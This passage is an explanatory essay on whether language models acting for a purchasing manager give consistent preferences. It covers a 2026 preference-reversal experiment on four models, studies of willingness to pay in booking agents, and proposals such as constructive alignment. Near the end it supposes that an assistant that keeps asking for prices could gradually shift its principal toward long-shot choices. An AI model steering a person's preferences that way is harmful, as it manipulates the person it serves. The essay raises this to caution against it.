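People's answers may depend on the question, and a preregistered experiment in 2026 gives some reason to doubt that a language model that knows its principal well would give steadier answers on her behalf. Four models (Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5) chose between a P-bet and a $-bet in each of 28 pairs. In separate conversations, they named a selling price for each gamble. The experimenter asked every question ten times and calculated how often a randomly drawn choice would conflict with a randomly drawn pair of prices.

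| Conflict between choice and prices | Lowest reasoning settings | Highest reasoning settings |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P-bet, priced the $-bet higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the $-bet, priced the P-bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total | 48.4% | 30.7% |

Answering by coin flip would produce conflicts 50 per cent of the time, split equally between the two rows, whereas the models' conflicts were mostly the same reversal that people make. The models seldom contradicted themselves when one gamble was clearly better than the other, so they could compare gambles well enough. More reasoning reduced conflicts in all four models, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5, but nearly a third of the answers still conflicted.

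The reason for the reversals is unclear. The models may weigh probabilities and prizes differently in the two tasks, or they may have picked up the pattern from published examples of preference reversals. One task may also be noisier than the other. How often a model chose the P-bet and how often it priced the P-bet higher differed by an average of 34 percentage points at the lowest settings and 27 at the highest. Unequal noise can produce a gap of that size, as it can in people. Whatever the cause, the purchasing manager's assistant would sign different contracts depending on which question it put to the model.

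These models were giving their own answers, and a model speaking for a particular person might do better. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) comes closer to that situation, because its models made judgements from a description of someone's preferences. GPT-5.5's answers were significantly inconsistent in 37 of 96 cases on one test and 40 of 48 on another, but two ways of asking clearly pointed in opposite directions in only one of those 144 cases. The model's figures were therefore less reliable than its rankings. The paper recommends checking a model's judgements against those of real people where possible. It also notes that people are inconsistent too, so a designer needs to know whether the model is any worse than the person it replaces, and that comparison requires answers from the people themselves.

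A model can also be consistent without being useful to its principal. *PriceBench* (2026) tested models as booking agents, and its ranking of six models by willingness to pay stayed broadly the same when the prompt format changed (the correlation with the original ranking was never below .60). But that willingness to pay is the model's own, so a manager who switched models could pay more for the same trip. Telling the model about her does not reliably fix this. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that giving models a persona or examples that favoured expensive options enormously inflated their willingness to pay, and that paraphrasing the question also made the estimates vary widely. A model may have learned some of its sensitivity to wording from people's labels, and Ghafouri and colleagues would prefer models not to learn this sensitivity.

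### Aiming at something other than preferences

Some researchers conclude that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not assume that it knows what a person wants, or that what she wanted in one situation carries over to another. When two options seem incomparable to her, it helps her make an informed choice and leaves the decision with her, rather than pretending to know which is better.

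This is sound advice for the purchasing manager's assistant, and it explains why picking a winner from her conflicting answers would be wrong even if the pick turned out well. But the assistant can't respect the conflict until it discovers it, and if it asks only one question, it will see a clear preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant would still have to learn what each user prefers. They describe a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options on each of her values, works out how to trade the values off where she can, and then acts. The manager can complete the first stage because she knows which contract is more reliable and which could save more. The form of the question affects how she trades reliability off against possible savings, and an assistant that aims at her values has to ask about that trade-off too.

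Agreed standards could sometimes make it unnecessary to ask her. Her company might have a rule that buyers take the higher average saving on any contract worth less than $100,000, and the assistant could then sign the long shot. But whoever wrote that rule had to weigh average savings against reliability, and the directors might well have chosen a different rule if a consultant had asked them to put a price on reliability instead of asking which rule they preferred. One advantage of a rule is that people can argue about it openly before anyone knows which contracts it will decide.

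Kanwal and Tran go further and treat each question as an intervention in what a person wants. In their proposal, *constructive alignment*, an AI system is responsible for how it influences her preferences over time. Those preferences should stay coherent and well informed, the system should not manipulate them, and on reflection she should endorse how they develop. This addresses a danger that the other proposals can miss. An assistant that asks its principal to price contracts every week for a year may teach her to judge them by the largest possible saving, until she chooses long shots too. Her prices and choices would then agree, and an assistant that only checked for agreement would find nothing wrong.

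To apply this standard, the assistant would have to ask her whether she endorses the change. Since people tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it, she may approve of whichever contract she signed. Her answer would be more informative if she were asked before signing, or by someone who had not been asking her for prices all year.
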